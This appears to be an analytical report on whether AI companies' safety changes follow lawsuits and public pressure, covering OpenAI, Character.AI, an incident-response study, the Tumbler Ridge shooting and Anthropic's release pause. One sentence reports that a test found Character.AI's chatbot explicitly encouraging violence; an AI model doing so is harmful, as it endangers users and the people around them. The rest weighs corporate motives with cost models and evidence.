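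The dates also make it hard to credit the update to the first lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, which Adam Raine's parents filed on 26 August. They filed it five weeks before the update, but OpenAI had already written in the document accompanying GPT-5's earlier launch that it was working on better tests and safeguards for emotional distress. This work had therefore begun before the lawsuit, though the lawsuit may have sped it up or brought it more money.

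### Character.AI's safeguards and their dates

Character.AI is a better candidate for a response to pressure, because it made large changes and several closely followed lawsuits or political threats.

| Date | Pressure | What Character.AI did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sued over her son's suicide | Announced safety hires, a suicide-prevention pop-up and changes for minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sued | Three days later, announced a separate model for teenagers and planned parental controls |
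| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry, and more families sued | |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots | |
| 28 October 2025 | Two senators proposed banning AI companions for minors | The next day, announced an end to open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November |
| January 2026 | California's law took effect | Announced settlements with several families |

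*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) lists the safety hires as a response to Garcia's lawsuit. But the company said when it announced them that it had made them over the previous six months, so they came before the lawsuit, though probably after the boy's death in February 2024. The company announced its separate model for teenagers three days after the Texas lawsuit, too soon to have built it in response, so that lawsuit can at most have influenced the timing of the announcement.

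Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors is the strongest case because the company gave up some business to impose it. Its chief executive said that fewer than 10% of users reported being minors, but they were presumably among its keenest users. California's law required reminders and a procedure for suicidal users but not a ban, so Character.AI went further than it had to. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, which fits concern for its reputation and an attempt to head off a stricter law equally well.

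The ban also changed who could use the chatbot, which isn't the same as making its replies safer. *Killer Apps* tested chatbots while the ban was taking effect and found that only Character.AI explicitly encouraged violence.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues argue that safety improvements come only after documented harm, citing Character.AI, Replika and ChatGPT. That claim is too strong, because a safeguard that prevents harm from the start leaves no incident for researchers to find. A better test would compare how Character.AI and similar apps that nobody had sued treated teenagers before and after each lawsuit.

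### How organisations respond to incidents

Popchanovska and colleagues took 9,705 entries from three incident databases, covering all kinds of AI, and had a language model extract the reported responses from one news article per entry. The model found no response, or no real AI incident, in 29% of entries. The researchers classified nearly all the rest. The ranges below show how results varied across the three databases, and an entry can appear in several rows.

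| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police, regulators or legislators | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of the system | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation, other payments or market restrictions | 12.6–15.8% |
| Training or support for the people affected | 10.8–16.5% |
| Denial, avoidance or delay | 3.3–4.4% |

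Restriction comes closest of these to a visible fix, and it appears in at most a quarter of the classified entries. The real share of fixes could be higher, because retraining and other internal repairs rarely make the news, or lower, because the researchers counted announcements without checking whether anyone made the announced changes.

The low figure for denial and delay is weak evidence that companies rarely respond in these ways. The researchers point out that a company that says nothing usually gives journalists nothing to report. They also used the first article linked to each incident, which would often appear before a company had time to delay, let alone settle a lawsuit. Some labels are also doubtful. For example, one entry counts as denial because an executive told a protester, "I heard your protest, thank you."

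The classification was reasonably consistent. Two human annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.76, and each agreed more closely with the model than with the other. But every incident in these databases became public, so there are no unpublicised failures to compare them with. The figures describe what organisations do under scrutiny, but we can't tell from them how much of it they would have done anyway.

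### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a user in British Columbia, Canada, over conversations about gun violence. Human reviewers examined the account, and OpenAI banned it without telling the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at her former school in Tumbler Ridge, and then herself.

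OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the company's decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. She wrote that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. She also disclosed that the user had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the user's name.

Victims and their families give a different account. Seven sued OpenAI in April, and 30 more plaintiffs joined in September, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended telling the police and that company leaders overruled the team. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) quotes their claim that OpenAI treated possible deaths as "an acceptable cost of protecting the corporate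 brand". Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports the allegation that the global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked the referral.

OpenAI denies this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said Lehane was not involved in the original decision and that the investigators don't report to him. Sam Altman admitted a mistake when he apologised to the community for not alerting the police, but his apology isn't evidence of the motive.

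British Columbia filed its own lawsuit on 21 September, seeking an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, and money for costs such as a replacement school. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) says the province, relying on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, blames Altman and other leaders for overruling staff. The complaints emphasise different decision-makers, and no court has yet tested either version.

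Kwon's denial and O'Leary's explanation could both be true even if reputation played a part. A company worried about accusations of spying on its users might set a high threshold for every referral, and its reviewers could then apply that threshold honestly. Internal messages about how OpenAI chose the threshold would be better evidence than an account of who attended one meeting.

### How reputation can reward silence

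A developer that reports a user risks complaints about privacy, and a police raid on someone who was only writing a story. If it stays silent, it risks being blamed for an attack. Let $a$ be the chance that a flagged user attacks someone, $b$ the chance that the earlier flag then becomes public, $D$ the resulting cost to the developer, and $R$ the average cost to it of making a report. Silence is cheaper when

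$$abD < R.$$

Suppose that one flagged user in 10,000 goes on to attack, that a public scandal costs the developer $500 million, and that reporting a user costs $10,000 on average. If half of the flags on eventual attackers would become public, not reporting has an expected cost of $25,000 per flagged user, so the developer reports. If only one in ten would, the expected cost falls to $5,000 and the developer does not report, even though the danger to the public is the same.

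This doesn't prove that OpenAI reasoned this way. Silence also isn't always wrong, since in the example 9,999 of every 10,000 reports would concern people who were never going to attack anyone. But the developer's calculation depends on how well it can keep a secret. Whistleblowers and courts make secrets harder to keep, so they can give the developer a reason to be honest when concern for reputation alone would not.

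OpenAI remained secretive after the shooting. In *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, Weichel (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained that OpenAI would not give the conversations to the province. A company facing lawsuits has legal reasons to withhold evidence, but without the conversations, outsiders can't judge whether ChatGPT encouraged the attack, helped with it or discouraged it.

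Lawsuits like these could discourage developers from looking for users who are planning attacks, because the suits depend heavily on what OpenAI knew. A developer that never looks has no flags for a whistleblower to reveal. Courts could remove the advantage of not looking by also holding developers liable for dangers they should have looked for.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible "several months ago", so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred. If that is accurate, the change probably came before the shooting and so wasn't caused by it. She also wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new criteria.

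In the letter, OpenAI also made new promises, including a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds used by its automated systems. It made them 16 days after the shooting and two days after meeting Canadian ministers. The Logic reported that the government had threatened legislation unless the company changed, and BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reported that the minister was considering a range of measures. Because OpenAI faced public anger and the threat of a law at the same time, we can't tell from this episode what anger alone would have achieved.

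Comparing how many reports each developer made to the police before and after February 2026 would be more informative. If OpenAI's reports increased and its rivals' did not, pressure on OpenAI would be the likely cause. If every developer's reports increased, the rivals may have learned from OpenAI's experience. O'Leary promised transparency about referrals, which could supply part of the data.

### Anthropic's release pause

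On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

Anthropic's pause on releasing new models seems to count against the view that developers act only after a scandal, because Anthropic is giving up sales while its rivals remain free to release their own models. But the pause could still be in its commercial interest. Anthropic sells to companies that care about security, advertises its caution, and is preparing to sell shares, so serious misuse now would be unusually expensive. It can also keep selling its existing models.

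Let $K$ be the profit that Anthropic loses by pausing, $L$ the expected losses from misuse that it avoids, and $B$ the value of looking responsible. A company that cared only about profit would pause if

$$L + B > K.$$

If the pause costs $300 million and removes a 2% chance of a $5 billion loss, it avoids an average loss of $100 million. It is worthwhile financially only if the gain in reputation is worth at least another $200 million. Outsiders could estimate $K$ from what earlier releases earned, but $B$ is very hard to measure. Claude's downloads surged after Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract in February, so a decision that looks like a sacrifice may partly pay for itself, and managers can learn to expect that.

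The best evidence of conviction would be a pause that continued after it had clearly become unprofitable, for instance because a rival had released a better model and business customers were leaving. The evidence would also be stronger if Anthropic published the standard its filters must meet and let outsiders decide whether they met it, because a company that decides for itself can call its filters good enough once the pause becomes too expensive. Spending on safeguards that customers and investors will never hear about would also suggest conviction, but outsiders would normally need internal documents to find it.

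Even these signs could mislead. A commercially motivated company might accept a year of losses to protect its reputation for the next ten, and a sincerely cautious one might end the pause early because it believed falling behind would leave less careful developers in charge. The motive still matters for predicting what Anthropic will do, because a commercial motive should weaken when customers stop rewarding caution, while conviction depends on who runs the company and how much control its shareholders have.
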